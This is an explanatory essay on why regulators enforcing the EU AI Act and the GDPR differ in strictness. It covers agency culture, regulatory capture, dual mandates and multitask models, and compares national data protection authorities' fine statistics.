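# How a regulator's institutional mission shapes the strictness of AI enforcement

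## Who enforces AI rules and what an agency's mission is

Public agencies enforce government rules on artificial intelligence (AI). Some governments create a new agency for this, but many use an existing one with another purpose, such as protecting personal data, licensing telecoms networks or checking consumer products. Scholars of public administration have long argued that existing agencies carry their old purpose into new work, so the same law can be stricter for companies under one agency than under another. This raises the questions of whether an agency's mission and culture predict how strictly it enforces AI rules, and whether governments choose particular agencies because they expect them to be lenient.

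Suppose a haulage company fits its lorries with cameras that read drivers' faces for anger and stress. The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, bans emotion recognition in the workplace, except for medical and safety purposes. The company claims the safety exception, arguing that angry drivers are dangerous. In one country the case goes to a privacy authority, whose lawyers have spent years on workplace surveillance and will probably ask whether anyone needs to film a driver's face at all. In another it goes to a telecoms regulator, whose engineers and economists are used to keeping a market open and may ask whether the product works as its manual describes. The Act leaves room for both questions, and they could easily lead to different decisions. Both kinds of regulator appear on the list of national contact points in the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under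 the AI Act*, which includes Luxembourg's data protection commission and Lithuania's communications regulator.

### Written mandate and working culture

An agency's institutional mission is the goal lawmakers created it to serve, both as written in its statute and as understood by its staff. Agency culture is the set of habits, professional norms and purposes that guide staff where the law leaves them a choice.

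The written part of an agency's mission seldom determines how strictly it enforces the rules. Rainey, Jung and colleagues (2014) report that scholars agree almost unanimously that public bodies have vaguer, more numerous and more conflicting goals than business firms. The AI Act, for example, aims to improve the internal market, widen the uptake of AI, provide strong protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, and support innovation. An official could cite these aims to justify either fining the haulage company or closing its case.

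The standard account of what fills the gap comes from the American political scientist James Q. Wilson, whose book *Bureaucracy* (1989) compared armies, prisons, schools and regulators. Wilson held that each agency builds a culture around its critical tasks, meaning a lasting, shared way of thinking about what the central work is and how colleagues should deal with one another. He kept the phrase "sense of mission" for agencies in which almost everyone shares and warmly endorses that culture, such as the US Forest Service and the FBI. According to The Regulatory Review's summary of Wilson, *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012), front-line staff shape the culture more than leaders do, through what they do, how they do it and what they pass on to newcomers.

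The economists Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, modelled organisations whose staff believe in the goal, and found that a good match between staff and mission reduces the need for strong financial incentives. The same match can entrench conservatism and resistance to innovation. Wilson had already described how staff put less energy into tasks outside their agency's culture, and how agencies resist new tasks that seem foreign to it. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director for almost half a century, kept his agents out of drug enforcement, partly because he feared that drug money would corrupt them.

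For AI, this suggests that an agency given the AI Act as an extra duty will tend to interpret it in light of its older duties. A privacy authority would pursue systems that misuse personal data but might neglect a faulty industrial controller that poses no privacy risk. A telecoms regulator might do the opposite. If so, mission affects which breaches an agency pursues at least as much as its overall severity, and "strict" or "lenient" may be the wrong label for an agency that is strict only about some things.

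Fear of blame, like conviction, can make an agency strict. Law & Liberty's *Competency in Administration*, a review of Wilson's book, cites his passage on the US Food and Drug Administration, which was reluctant to approve drugs that might turn out to have dangerous side effects and bring public denunciation. The agency's strictness came largely from the kind of mistake the public would blame it for.

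Wilson's book, subtitled *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It*, treats culture as only part of the explanation. Agencies also serve goals they did not choose, with money and staff that others control, so managers watch legislatures, courts, politicians and interest groups as closely as they watch the task. In *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, his former student John DiIulio quotes Wilson's list of what influences officials who are free to choose: workload, the expectations of colleagues and peers, and their own convictions. Only the last two belong to culture, and a regulator that opens few cases may simply have too few people.

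Howard-Grenville, Bertels and Boren (2015), in *What Regulators Need to Know About Organizational Culture*, define culture as members' shared beliefs together with the actions that those beliefs guide and that sustain them. They avoid the word "values" because the values people profess are poor predictors of what they do. They also warn that people often invoke culture to "explain the unexplainable". Anyone who infers a soft culture from soft enforcement, and then cites the culture to explain the enforcement, is reasoning in a circle. The claim needs separate evidence, such as the wording of the statute, the professions an agency hires from, or its conduct in older fields. An agency may also have more than one culture, since most organisations contain subcultures and regulators have strong professional ones, so the lawyers and engineers of one authority may disagree about the lorry cameras.

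### Where officials have a choice

Enforcement strictness is how likely an agency is to investigate and sanction a breach, how soon it does so, and how heavily. It depends on five steps, and officials have discretion in all of them: detecting a breach, opening a case, moving it along, deciding that the company broke the law, and choosing a sanction. The rules for the AI Office, the European Commission service that supervises general-purpose AI models, illustrate this discretion well because lawmakers spelled out its powers over AI systems in July 2026 in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

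Detection depends on how hard an agency looks and on what its inspectors can easily see. The Commission expects complaints to be essential, and any person or company may file one. National authorities may also monitor systems remotely and demand documentation, data sets and source code. An authority that only waits for complaints will probably hear about cameras in lorry cabs, since drivers can see them, but much less about a scoring model that lowers a job applicant's ranking. Wilson observed that inspectors at OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, found visible safety hazards easier to deal with than slow threats to health, although their statute covered both.

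When the AI Office has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, it can choose whether to open an investigation. A national authority can ask it to act, and the AI Office then has four months to announce that it will or give its reasons for declining. This creates some pressure to act, because other regulators can see when the AI Office declines, but it does not require the AI Office to open a case.

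The new articles constrain speed even less, with no deadline for finishing an investigation. They set a limitation period of five years, which for a continuing breach starts only when the breach ends. Agencies in two countries could impose the same fine on the same company, one after eight months and the other after four years, and in the second country the product might stay on sale throughout.

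At the next step, the AI Office must adopt a decision if it finds a company in breach. Before that happens, the company can offer commitments, and the AI Office may make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This can fix a product quickly or let the company off lightly, depending largely on how demanding officials are about the commitments they accept. The legal standards also leave room for judgment. Under a new ban on AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent, some providers escape liability if their safeguards are "reasonable and adequate".

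The sanction is the last and most visible step in enforcement. A finding of breach "may" carry a fine, which for a banned practice can reach 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National penalty rules may also include warnings and non-monetary measures, and states must consider the economic viability of smaller firms. Public enforcement statistics mostly count fines, so they mostly measure this step. An agency with few fines may be lenient, but it may also have ended most breaches with a letter or received few complaints.

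### Who enforces the AI Act

In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, from the European Parliament's research service, Marcelin (2026) describes the Act's system as a hybrid of national and central enforcement. The national part is dominant, and Marcelin identifies uneven enforcement as a likely difficulty. Each of the 27 member states must name at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority.

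A notifying authority designates the independent bodies that assess high-risk AI systems before sale. Once a system is on the market, a market surveillance authority enforces the rules. It investigates, orders corrections and imposes fines. A country may have several market surveillance authorities, such as a financial supervisor for AI in banks. One of them serves as the country's single point of contact for the public, the Commission and other states.

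The AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses. The Omnibus extended the office's remit to AI systems whose maker, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying model, and to AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure, courts, and some police, border and financial uses. A company that sells a CV-sorting tool running on its own general-purpose model therefore answers to the AI Office. A start-up that builds the same tool on another company's model answers to a national authority, as does an unrelated employer that uses either product.

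Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, have a supporting role. They can obtain documentation about an AI system through the market surveillance authority when their work requires it. They keep the powers other laws give them, but the Act does not let them fine anyone for breaching it.

Article 70 requires national authorities to act independently, impartially and without bias. They need adequate money, technology and staff, including enough permanent personnel who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, safety risks and the relevant standards. States must review these resources every year and report on them to the Commission every two years. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 70 Designation of national competent authorities and single points of contact* prints the article beside the recitals that explain it.

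Under the EU AI Act, a state may appoint "any kind of public entity" (recital 153) as its national authority. Article 70 sets no minimum budget or headcount and does not exclude bodies that also promote the industry. It requires authorities to act independently but does not require them to be independent of ministers, and Ireland's contact point is a minister. The EU's data protection law, by contrast, forbids the heads of privacy authorities to take instructions from anyone.

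### Which duties apply in December 2026

Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* records that the Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. It postponed the heaviest part of the Act. The two main stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that governments had been slow to set up their national authorities. States had until 2 August 2025 to name their enforcers, but by March 2026 the Commission's list showed contact points for only eight of them.

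| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Eight bans, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work | 2 February 2025 |
| Rules for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Most remaining provisions, including disclosure duties for chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for generators on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
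| High-risk uses such as hiring, exam scoring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 (before the Omnibus: 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (before the Omnibus: 2 August 2027) |

Even after these later dates, the high-risk rules will not cover every system. A system already on the market when they start to apply is exempt unless its maker significantly changes the design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For now, a national authority can act on banned practices and transparency, including in the case of the lorry cameras, but it cannot yet enforce the rules on hiring or credit tools.

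### Data protection authorities and enforcers elsewhere

Because the Act is so new, most of the evidence on how European regulators treat AI comes from an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR has applied since May 2018 and sets the conditions under which organisations may collect and use information about identifiable people. Each member state has an independent data protection authority (DPA) that enforces it and can order an organisation to stop using data and fine it up to 4% of worldwide turnover.

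Data protection authorities (DPAs) were the first European regulators to act on modern AI because they had the powers to do so and a reason to use them. Developers train models on text and images that contain personal data, and chatbots collect more with every conversation. Italy's DPA acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, almost two years before the AI Act's first bans took effect.

Under the GDPR, the DPA of the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases against it, in cooperation with the other DPAs. A company's choice of headquarters can therefore decide which regulator's habits matter most to it. Critics most often raise the case of Ireland, where many large technology firms have their EU headquarters.

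Governments outside the EU have chosen different enforcers. In South Korea, the science ministry enforces the AI law. In the United States, state attorneys general enforce many state AI laws, including Texas's. They are usually elected politicians as well as prosecutors. Britain has no general AI act, and its existing regulators for privacy, finance, competition and communications each apply their own laws to AI in their fields.

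## How industry influence and conflicting duties can make a regulator lenient

A regulator may be lenient with an industry because companies have influenced it, or because enforcement competes with its other duties. Economists and political scientists developed both explanations long before anyone regulated AI, mostly by studying American railways, airlines, banks and drug companies. Some versions give an agency's mission almost no role, while others treat it as a main cause of leniency.

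### Concentrated gains and scattered costs

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator's decisions are steered toward the interests of the industry it regulates and away from the public interest. The idea comes mainly from the Chicago economist George Stigler, although he never used the phrase in his famous article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in their chapter *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

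Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) starts from the state's power to coerce. A government can tax, keep newcomers out of a market, fix prices and hamper rival products, and any of these can be worth a fortune to a few firms. The cost is spread over millions of people, each of whom loses too little to find out about it or organise against it. The firms do organise, and they offer political parties the votes and resources that parties need. If a politician turns away ten large industries, all ten will support a more cooperative successor. Quotas on imported oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, and Stigler thought voters would have rejected them in a direct and informed vote, but candidates do not win office by opposing oil quotas.

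Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that every American state set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. He expected tighter limits where rail journeys were short, because trucks competed best there, and looser ones where many farmers owned trucks. He found both patterns. Together with road quality, they accounted for about half of the variation in limits between states for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. His second test, on the dates when states began to license barbers, lawyers and other occupations, gave weaker results, and he admitted that more than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant.

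Stigler's theory implies that changing the AI enforcer matters only if the new agency has different political supporters. He thought it was a waste of time to preach to regulators or the people who appoint them. He wrote that reformers who wanted a different commission would have to change its political support and stop rewarding commissioners for their services to the industry. On this view, moving AI enforcement from a telecoms regulator to a privacy authority would achieve little by itself, because AI companies would use the same money and organisation to influence either.

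In a later note that the Harvard scholars Carpenter and Moss (2014) quote in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Stigler named a result that would contradict his theory. A group with much to gain and low costs of organising would have to lose to a group with less to gain and higher costs. A heavy fine on a well-organised company for the sake of millions of unorganised users would look like such a case, unless the company's rivals had lobbied for it. Stigler's followers seldom looked for counterexamples. The economist Roger Noll warned that every policy creates winners, so a search for winners is almost bound to succeed. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, judged the economists' version of capture the most promising theory available but found significant weaknesses in both its reasoning and the evidence for it.

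In "Toward a More General Theory of Regulation" (1976), Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, argued that a regulator wants political support from both producers and consumers and so gives each side something, whereas Stigler's theory had a single winner. The same reasoning applies to strictness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency's current strictness is s. One more unit of strictness gains it 10 − s units of support from the public, who care less about each further step, and loses it s units from industry, which minds each step more. At s = 2, tightening would gain 8 units and lose 2, so the agency tightens. At s = 8, tightening would gain 2 and lose 8, so it relaxes. It settles at s = 5, where the gain and the loss are equal.

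If a scandal raises the public's side to 14 − s, the agency's strictness rises to 7. If instead the industry organises better, so that its side rises to 2s, strictness drops to about 3.3. Peltzman's regulator therefore rarely serves industry alone, and its strictness should change with events. He expected regulation to favour producers in slumps and consumers in booms. An agency that kept the same strictness through a scandal, a recession and a lobbying campaign would be evidence against his model.

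### Hidden evidence and ageing agencies

Neither economist explains how an official does the industry a favour, but Laffont and Tirole describe a mechanism in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). A legislature wants to control a firm but cannot see how the firm works, so it sends an agency to find out. The agency sometimes discovers something that would cost the firm money if reported. It can report the discovery or claim that it found nothing, and the firm will reward silence, perhaps with a later job rather than cash.

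If an agency's honest report to the legislature would cost a firm 10 million euros, and half the value of any secret payment is lost in disguising it, the firm can offer the agency at most 5 million euros' worth of benefit. The legislature can match this offer by rewarding honest reports, or it can reduce the firm's potential loss. Laffont and Tirole find that the best response includes giving interest groups less to gain or lose from the agency's decisions. For regulated firms, this means contracts that let them keep a smaller share of any savings they make. An industry's power also grows with the gap between what it knows and what the legislature knows, so influence does not depend only on how much a group is willing to pay.

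That last result matters for AI because a developer usually knows far more about its system than any official does. It implies that leniency should be more common where only the company and the agency have seen the evidence, such as a hidden scoring model, than where outsiders can see the breach, such as a camera in a lorry cab. If enforcement records showed equal leniency in both kinds of case, that would count against this prediction and suggest another cause. Even the predicted pattern would not be conclusive, because an agency without engineers would also miss hidden breaches even if it concealed nothing.

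In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein described a life cycle in which commissions become lenient as they age. Public anger over some abuse leads to a statute, and a young commission enforces it with zeal against better-equipped opponents. Then the public and the legislature lose interest, and the commission has to deal with the industry without their support. It settles into routine and eventually protects the companies it once fought.

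A letter from 1892 partly inspired the idea of regulatory capture. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote it to a railway president who wanted the new Interstate Commerce Commission abolished. Olney advised him to keep the commission because it would become more inclined to "take the business and railroad view of things" as it grew older. Carpenter and Moss observe that scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, although it contains only a prediction by an interested party.

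Bernstein's life-cycle theory would fail for agencies that start out lenient or grow stricter with age. Its prediction for AI enforcement is ambiguous because many national authorities under the AI Act are old agencies with a new law, and it is unclear under the theory whether a new duty makes an old agency behave like a young one.

### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss think people diagnose regulatory capture far too easily, and they ask for three things first. The first is an account of the public interest clear enough that others could disprove it. The second is a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's. The third is evidence that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

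Capture would be hard to prove in the case of the haulage company's cameras. Suppose a telecoms regulator accepts that reading drivers' faces serves safety, and closes the case. The company has gained and had a strong motive to seek the result, but this doesn't prove capture. The regulator may have made a mistake, drifted from its statute or honestly agreed with the company. An investigator would need records of what the company did, and reason to think the regulator would otherwise have decided differently. Even showing that the decision went against the public interest would be hard, because the AI Act seeks both wider use of AI and strong protection from it, and an accuser would have to defend some way of weighing the two.

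Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real capture, and consider that the smaller danger. The best American example of capture is the Civil Aeronautics Board. It allowed no new major airline to start between its creation in 1938 and Stigler's article, and in 1975 a senior US Justice Department official told Congress that regulators generally used their discretion in favour of the people they regulated. Even in this case, Carpenter and Moss find proof of the industry's part elusive.

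They also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with the policy and the agency completely replaced. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but leaves the public better off than it would be without any. They expect weak capture to be common. The remedy for a weakly captured AI authority would be to repair it, since abolishing it would leave people worse off.

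Capture does not always make a regulator lenient. The industries Stigler described wanted strict rules because they kept competitors out, and a large AI developer might similarly welcome compliance costs that a start-up could not afford. Carpenter and Moss call influence that weakens rules or their enforcement "corrosive capture", and this is the kind at issue when critics accuse an AI regulator of being soft.

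### Influence without bribes or job offers

Officials can also come to share an industry's outlook while believing that they serve the public, which the law professor James Kwak calls cultural capture. His *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) opens with the case of Barbara Smiley, a Californian who sued Citibank in 1992 over late fees on her credit card. While the case was in the courts, the federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under federal law, this meant that only South Dakota, where Citibank had placed its card business, could limit the fees. Twenty-five states backed Smiley, but the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator. Kwak does not think this proves capture in the strict sense, because freeing banks from fifty sets of fee rules might have made credit cheaper, and officials could sincerely have thought so. He asks why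 officials' sincere opinions on contested questions like this so often favoured the banks.

Kwak's answer has three parts, each with some support from experiments on ordinary people. One is identity. When researchers sort strangers into arbitrary groups, people give more money to members of their own group and trust them more. Kwak describes a 2010 visit by staff from the new US consumer finance bureau to a large financial company. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person, who worked for the company's existing regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you."

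An industry's status can also influence regulators, through deference and imitation. In one bargaining experiment, players offered more money to people whom the organisers had labelled "stars", supposedly for doing well on a trivia quiz but in fact almost at random. Bankers had wealth, glamour and the backing of Nobel-winning economists, which helped them most on technical questions that officials could not judge for themselves. AI companies, with their well-paid researchers, may have a similar advantage.

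People are reluctant to disappoint those they will meet again, which can also make a regulator lenient. A study of supermarket cashiers found that a cashier's speed depended on the speed of the colleagues who could watch her from behind, but only if they often shared shifts. Regulators meet mostly with industry. Early in 2011, the chair of the US derivatives regulator estimated that more than 90% of its 475 recent meetings had been with large institutions or corporations.

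Kwak admits that cultural capture is nearly impossible to prove in a given case, since any belief has several causes, and he repeated this concession in full in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016). Comparing many officials is a more promising test. If his account is right, officials with close ties to companies should be more lenient than colleagues with the same powers, and the difference should be larger when the subject is complicated and staff are few. If well-connected officials sanctioned companies as often as the others did, that would be strong evidence against the theory. Moves between agencies and industry make a poor test because they create both friendships and hopes of a higher salary, so even a well-measured effect of this "revolving door" doesn't show which of the two caused it.

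Mission matters more in this account than in Stigler's. Before 2010, no US federal banking regulator had consumer protection as its main task, so people who wanted to protect consumers rarely applied to work at these agencies. The banks dealt with officials who already saw their job as keeping the market efficient.

### When duties compete for the same effort

An agency can neglect enforcement even if no company has influenced it. Some regulators have a dual mandate to promote an industry and to police it, and the two duties compete for staff time and attention. The standard analysis comes from a theory of pay, Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which considers an employee with several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. In their example, a teacher whose salary depends on pupils' test scores may spend more time on the basic skills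 that the tests cover and less on curiosity and creative thinking.

In their model the employee chooses how much effort to put into each task, and extra effort on one makes effort on the others more costly. If only the total matters for cost, the employee will work on two tasks at once only when an extra unit of effort earns the same in both. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI regulator's officials earn 3 per unit of effort on promotion (p) and 2 per unit on policing (e), and that effort costs them half the square of the total. They choose p and e to make this as large as possible:

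3p + 2e − (p + e)²/2

One more unit of effort costs the official p + e, their total effort so far. Promotion earns 3 a unit, so they keep going until the total reaches 3. At that point a unit of policing would cost 3 and earn only 2, so they do none. Their payoff is 9 − 4.5 = 4.5, and moving one of the three units to policing would cut it to 3.5. This happens even though the official doesn't dislike enforcement or owe anyone a favour. The table shows what changes the outcome.

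| Situation | Promotion | Policing |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: rewards of 3 and 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Twice the staff, same rewards | 6 | 0 |
| Reward for policing rises to 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Reward for promotion falls to 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Both rewards equal 3 | Any split of 3 units | Any split of 3 units |
| Two agencies, one for each task | 3 | 2 |
| One agency, but the tasks compete only partly | 2.67 | 0.67 |

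Doubling the staff halves the burden of any given total effort, but every extra hour goes to promotion, so a bigger budget alone does not solve the problem of a dual mandate. Cutting the reward for promotion raises policing from 0 to 2 units, even if the reward for policing stays the same, but total effort falls. Two separate agencies, each as large as the original, do 5 units of work in total, compared with 6 for one agency of double the size. However, 2 of those 5 units are policing, because neither agency has a reason to neglect its only task.

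The all-or-nothing results depend on the assumption that an hour spent on one task is exactly as tiring as an hour on the other. In the last row the cost is p²/2 + e²/2 + pe/2, so work on one task makes the other harder by a smaller amount, and officials do some of each. Enforcement still falls to a third of what a separate agency would do. If enforcement instead made promotion easier, for example because customers trusted inspected products, one agency with both duties could do more of each than two separate agencies would. Defenders of dual mandates have to show that this is usually the case.

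Politicians usually reward or punish an agency through means other than wages. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, lists budgets, wider or narrower jurisdiction, blocked initiatives and unpleasant hearings. Politicians use these tools in response to what they can see, and a minister can count the companies that open offices but not the unfair rejections that a good inspection prevented. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when one important task cannot be measured, the best policy may be to pay nothing extra for the measurable one. In their model, employees on a fixed wage work willingly up to a point and divide that effort as the employer asks. A government could similarly stop judging its AI regulator by the investment it attracts.

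Biber applies the theory to American agencies whose goals conflict. Congress tells the Federal Aviation Administration both to develop air transport and to keep it safe, and it tells the Food and Drug Administration both to approve drugs quickly and to keep out dangerous ones. He predicts that an agency will neglect a goal that is hard to measure and gets in the way of its primary goal, even if it wants exactly what Congress wants. Agencies seldom correct this themselves, because their history and the professions they hire from favour the primary goal.

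Like Wilson's account of culture, this predicts that a regulator will neglect particular breaches rather than be lenient in general. Politicians who foresee the neglect may even choose an agency because of it.

Biber's remedies include splitting the goals between agencies, which is often impractical because the goals are entangled, and bringing in another agency as a check. The second agency may act as a lobbyist, which comments on decisions, or as a regulator, which can block them. The equality bodies and other rights authorities under the AI Act are closer to lobbyists, since they have no power to fine. Governments have split several agencies that both promoted and regulated an industry. If enforcement did not rise after the duty to promote was removed, that would be evidence against the multitask theory.

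### Pressures toward strictness

By the same reasoning, a regulator can become stricter if its officials care about policing for its own sake, because their conviction works like an extra reward. In the example above, a private satisfaction worth 1.5 per unit would raise the return on policing from 2 to 3.5, and officials would drop promotion altogether. Kwak contrasts the bank regulators with the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose recruits tend to arrive with strong views about protecting the environment and see their job as resisting polluters. The legal scholars Nicholas Bagley and Richard Revesz doubt that ideology drives agency staff this much. They put more weight on career concerns, the desire to do good work, and professional norms, which might make a privacy lawyer strict in any agency that respected privacy law.

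Concern for reputation can also make a regulator strict, and it helps to explain the fear of blame that Wilson saw at the Food and Drug Administration. Daniel Carpenter's history of American drug regulation, *Reputation and Power* (2010), attributes the agency's power largely to its standing with doctors, scientists, politicians and companies. Approving a harmful drug would damage that standing. A similar concern gives AI regulators a reason to act on whatever already alarms the public. It can also make them timid, because an agency that wants to be seen as competent may avoid cases it could lose.

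In "Protection without Capture" (2004), Carpenter used a similar idea to challenge older theories of capture. He modelled a regulator that learns about products over time and responds to public pressure, and showed that established producers can gain an advantage without influencing it. Gentler treatment of familiar companies is therefore weak evidence of capture.

Officials may also go further than their statute allows. Critics say environmental groups have captured the Environmental Protection Agency, and Carpenter and Moss agree that unions or activists could in principle capture a regulator as an industry does. Courts should overturn a larger share of an agency's decisions if it oversteps its statute. A strict agency that usually wins on appeal is more likely to be enforcing the law as written.

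### Other reasons an agency may look lenient

Before attributing a difference in enforcement to mission, capture or a dual mandate, a researcher has to rule out more ordinary causes, most obviously budget. However, adjusting the figures for budget could remove the very influence the researcher hopes to find. An industry may have lobbied to keep the budget small, and Carpenter and Moss define capture to include influence on the law as well as on its application. The researcher therefore also needs to know who asked for the budget and why.

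Regulators also differ in their legal powers. One can fine a company directly, another has to persuade a prosecutor or a judge, and a third can only issue orders. Their fines would differ even if their officials had identical views. Time limits and rules of procedure add to these differences, because a company with good lawyers can use every hearing and right of reply to delay a decision.

Courts can weaken an agency whose officials want to be strict. Olney's 1892 letter, often cited in support of capture theory, describes the railway commission's functions as already "limited by the courts". Those limits are enough to explain weak supervision at the time, even if the commissioners had no sympathy for railways. Officials who expect judges to annul a large fine may reasonably choose a smaller one, or accept a promise to change the product. An outsider who sees only the small fine would not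 know why they chose it.

Differences in the mix of cases can mislead more than any of these. If one agency fines 30 of the 300 small shops it investigates and another fines 2 of 20 global platforms, both fine one company in ten. But the first would look far stricter in a ranking by number of fines, and the second would almost certainly look stricter in a ranking by total value. An agency's strictness can also affect which cases it gets, if companies choose to base themselves where they expect lenient treatment.

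## Enforcement differences among data protection authorities applying the same law

Europe's data protection authorities (DPAs) can be compared with legal powers and written goals held nearly constant. The GDPR applies in the 27 EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and gives every DPA the same list of more than twenty tasks, investigative powers, ceiling on fines and guarantee of independence. The wording of the law and the official mission can therefore hardly explain why two DPAs treat similar breaches very differently. The cause is more likely to be money, staff, national habits, the people in charge or their idea of the job.

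Slovakia's data protection authority (DPA) issued 542 fines in 2025, while the Czech DPA issued five. A few national differences weaken comparisons between DPAs, but they don't explain this gap. The Danish DPA cannot impose fines itself and has to ask the police to bring a case. Each country also decides whether its DPA may fine public bodies, and Germany divides the work among federal and state authorities.

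### Fines by country

Those two figures come from the annual report of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026), on which all the national authorities sit. The country figures add up to 2,161 fines worth €1.16 billion, although the report's text gives a slightly lower total. France and Ireland issued 4% of the fines but accounted for 88% of their total value. The average Slovak fine was €865. Ireland issued four fines, and one of them, €530 million against TikTok, made up almost all of the Irish total.

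The number of fines an authority issues is hard to interpret without knowing how many cases it handled. The campaign group noyb, which files many privacy complaints itself, used EDPB statistics to calculate the share of cases that ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023, including both complaints and investigations that authorities began on their own initiative. The average was 1.3%, according to noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025). The table lists some of the countries with the highest and lowest shares, together with their fines in 2025.

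| Country | Cases ending in a fine, 2018–2023 | Fines in 2025 | Total in 2025 | Average fine in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 6.84% | 542 | €0.47m | €865 |
| Bulgaria | 4.19% | 81 | €0.78m | €9,700 |
| Greece | 2.65% | 24 | €1.6m | €66,000 |
| Croatia | 2.54% | 13 | €6.7m | €517,000 |
| Ireland | 0.26% | 4 | €530.8m | €132.7m |
| Poland | 0.18% | 32 | €15.3m | €479,000 |
| France | 0.10% | 84 | €486.9m | €5.8m |
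| Netherlands | 0.03% | 4 | €1.2m | €301,000 |

Slovakia was the strictest country by share of cases fined and the most lenient of these eight by total or average fine. France fined in about one case in a thousand, but its average fine was almost 7,000 times Slovakia's.

Newspapers usually report total fines, which are the most misleading measure. The international law firm DLA Piper's annual *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) puts all fines since May 2018 at €7.1 billion. Ireland issued €4.04 billion of that, France €1.1 billion and Luxembourg €747 million. Luxembourg is in the top three because of a single €746 million fine against Amazon. Its DPA's other fines over more than seven years total roughly half a million euros.

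The Irish DPA issued eight of the ten largest fines because many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. Nine of the ten fines were against big technology companies. A DPA in a country without such headquarters would have had few chances to issue a fine of that size, however strict it was.

The totals have smaller faults too. Some authorities keep their fines confidential, companies have overturned others on appeal, and the French figure includes fines under separate rules on cookies and electronic communications. The totals also depend on who complains. Of the €4.29 billion that DPAs imposed between 2018 and 2023, noyb traces €1.69 billion to its own cases. Averages are just as unreliable. CMS, another law firm that tracks GDPR fines, found that the TikTok fine and a few other very large ones pushed the average for one type of breach far above the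 average for any other type.

An example with invented figures shows how much a ranking of authorities depends on the denominator. Authority A supervises several global platforms, B supervises a medium-sized economy, and C supervises a small one.

| Authority | Total fines | Cases | Turnover supervised | Fines per case | Fines as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €500m | 50,000 | €1,000bn | €10,000 | 0.05% |
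| B | €30m | 1,500 | €30bn | €20,000 | 0.10% |
| C | €4m | 100 | €2bn | €40,000 | 0.20% |

Ranked by total fines, the order of the authorities is A, B, C. Dividing the fines by the number of cases or by the turnover of the companies supervised reverses that order. Turnover is the better denominator for measuring how heavy a fine is, because the GDPR sets its highest fines as a percentage of a company's turnover, and a sum that would ruin a shop is trivial for a platform. But it would be hard to add up the turnover of every company an authority supervises, so researchers mostly use the number of cases.

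### Cases, complaints and delays

Authorities don't count cases the same way. According to *Data Protection Gatekeepers post-GDPR* (Sivan-Sevilla, 2022), Slovakia received 352 complaints in 2019 and 2020 combined, while the Netherlands received 27,854 in 2019 alone. The Dutch yearly rate per resident is about fifty times as high. A gap this large suggests that the two authorities count different things as complaints, though Dutch people may also complain more readily than Slovaks. Part of Slovakia's lead in noyb's ranking may therefore come from its small denominator.

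It is also unclear what share of complaints should end in a fine. Spain's DPA received 15,128 complaints and issued 378 fines in 2022, and Noyb compares those fines with the 3.7 million speeding tickets that Spanish drivers received that year. The comparison is weak because a speed camera records a clear breach, while a complaint is only an allegation that may be wrong or that the company may resolve at once. But the Spanish authority issued far more fines than most, so the comparison does show how rarely any DPA fines anyone.

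A better test would be to send the same complaint to many authorities and compare their responses. Noyb came close in August 2020, when it filed 101 complaints against websites that sent visitors' data to the United States through Google and Meta tools. The complaints shared a legal argument and a starting date, so the cases should have differed little in difficulty. By August 2023, 73 were still pending, according to noyb's *101 complaints overview* (2023). Sweden had closed all six of its cases and Luxembourg all three, while Poland had closed none of its five, Belgium none of its four and Estonia none of its three.

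Three years is a long time for near-identical complaints, and the cases themselves don't easily explain the differences between countries. Speed is only one part of strictness, however, because an authority can close cases quickly without punishing anyone. In ten of the 101 cases, the authority stopped investigating without ruling on whether the transfer had been illegal, usually because the website had dropped the tool.

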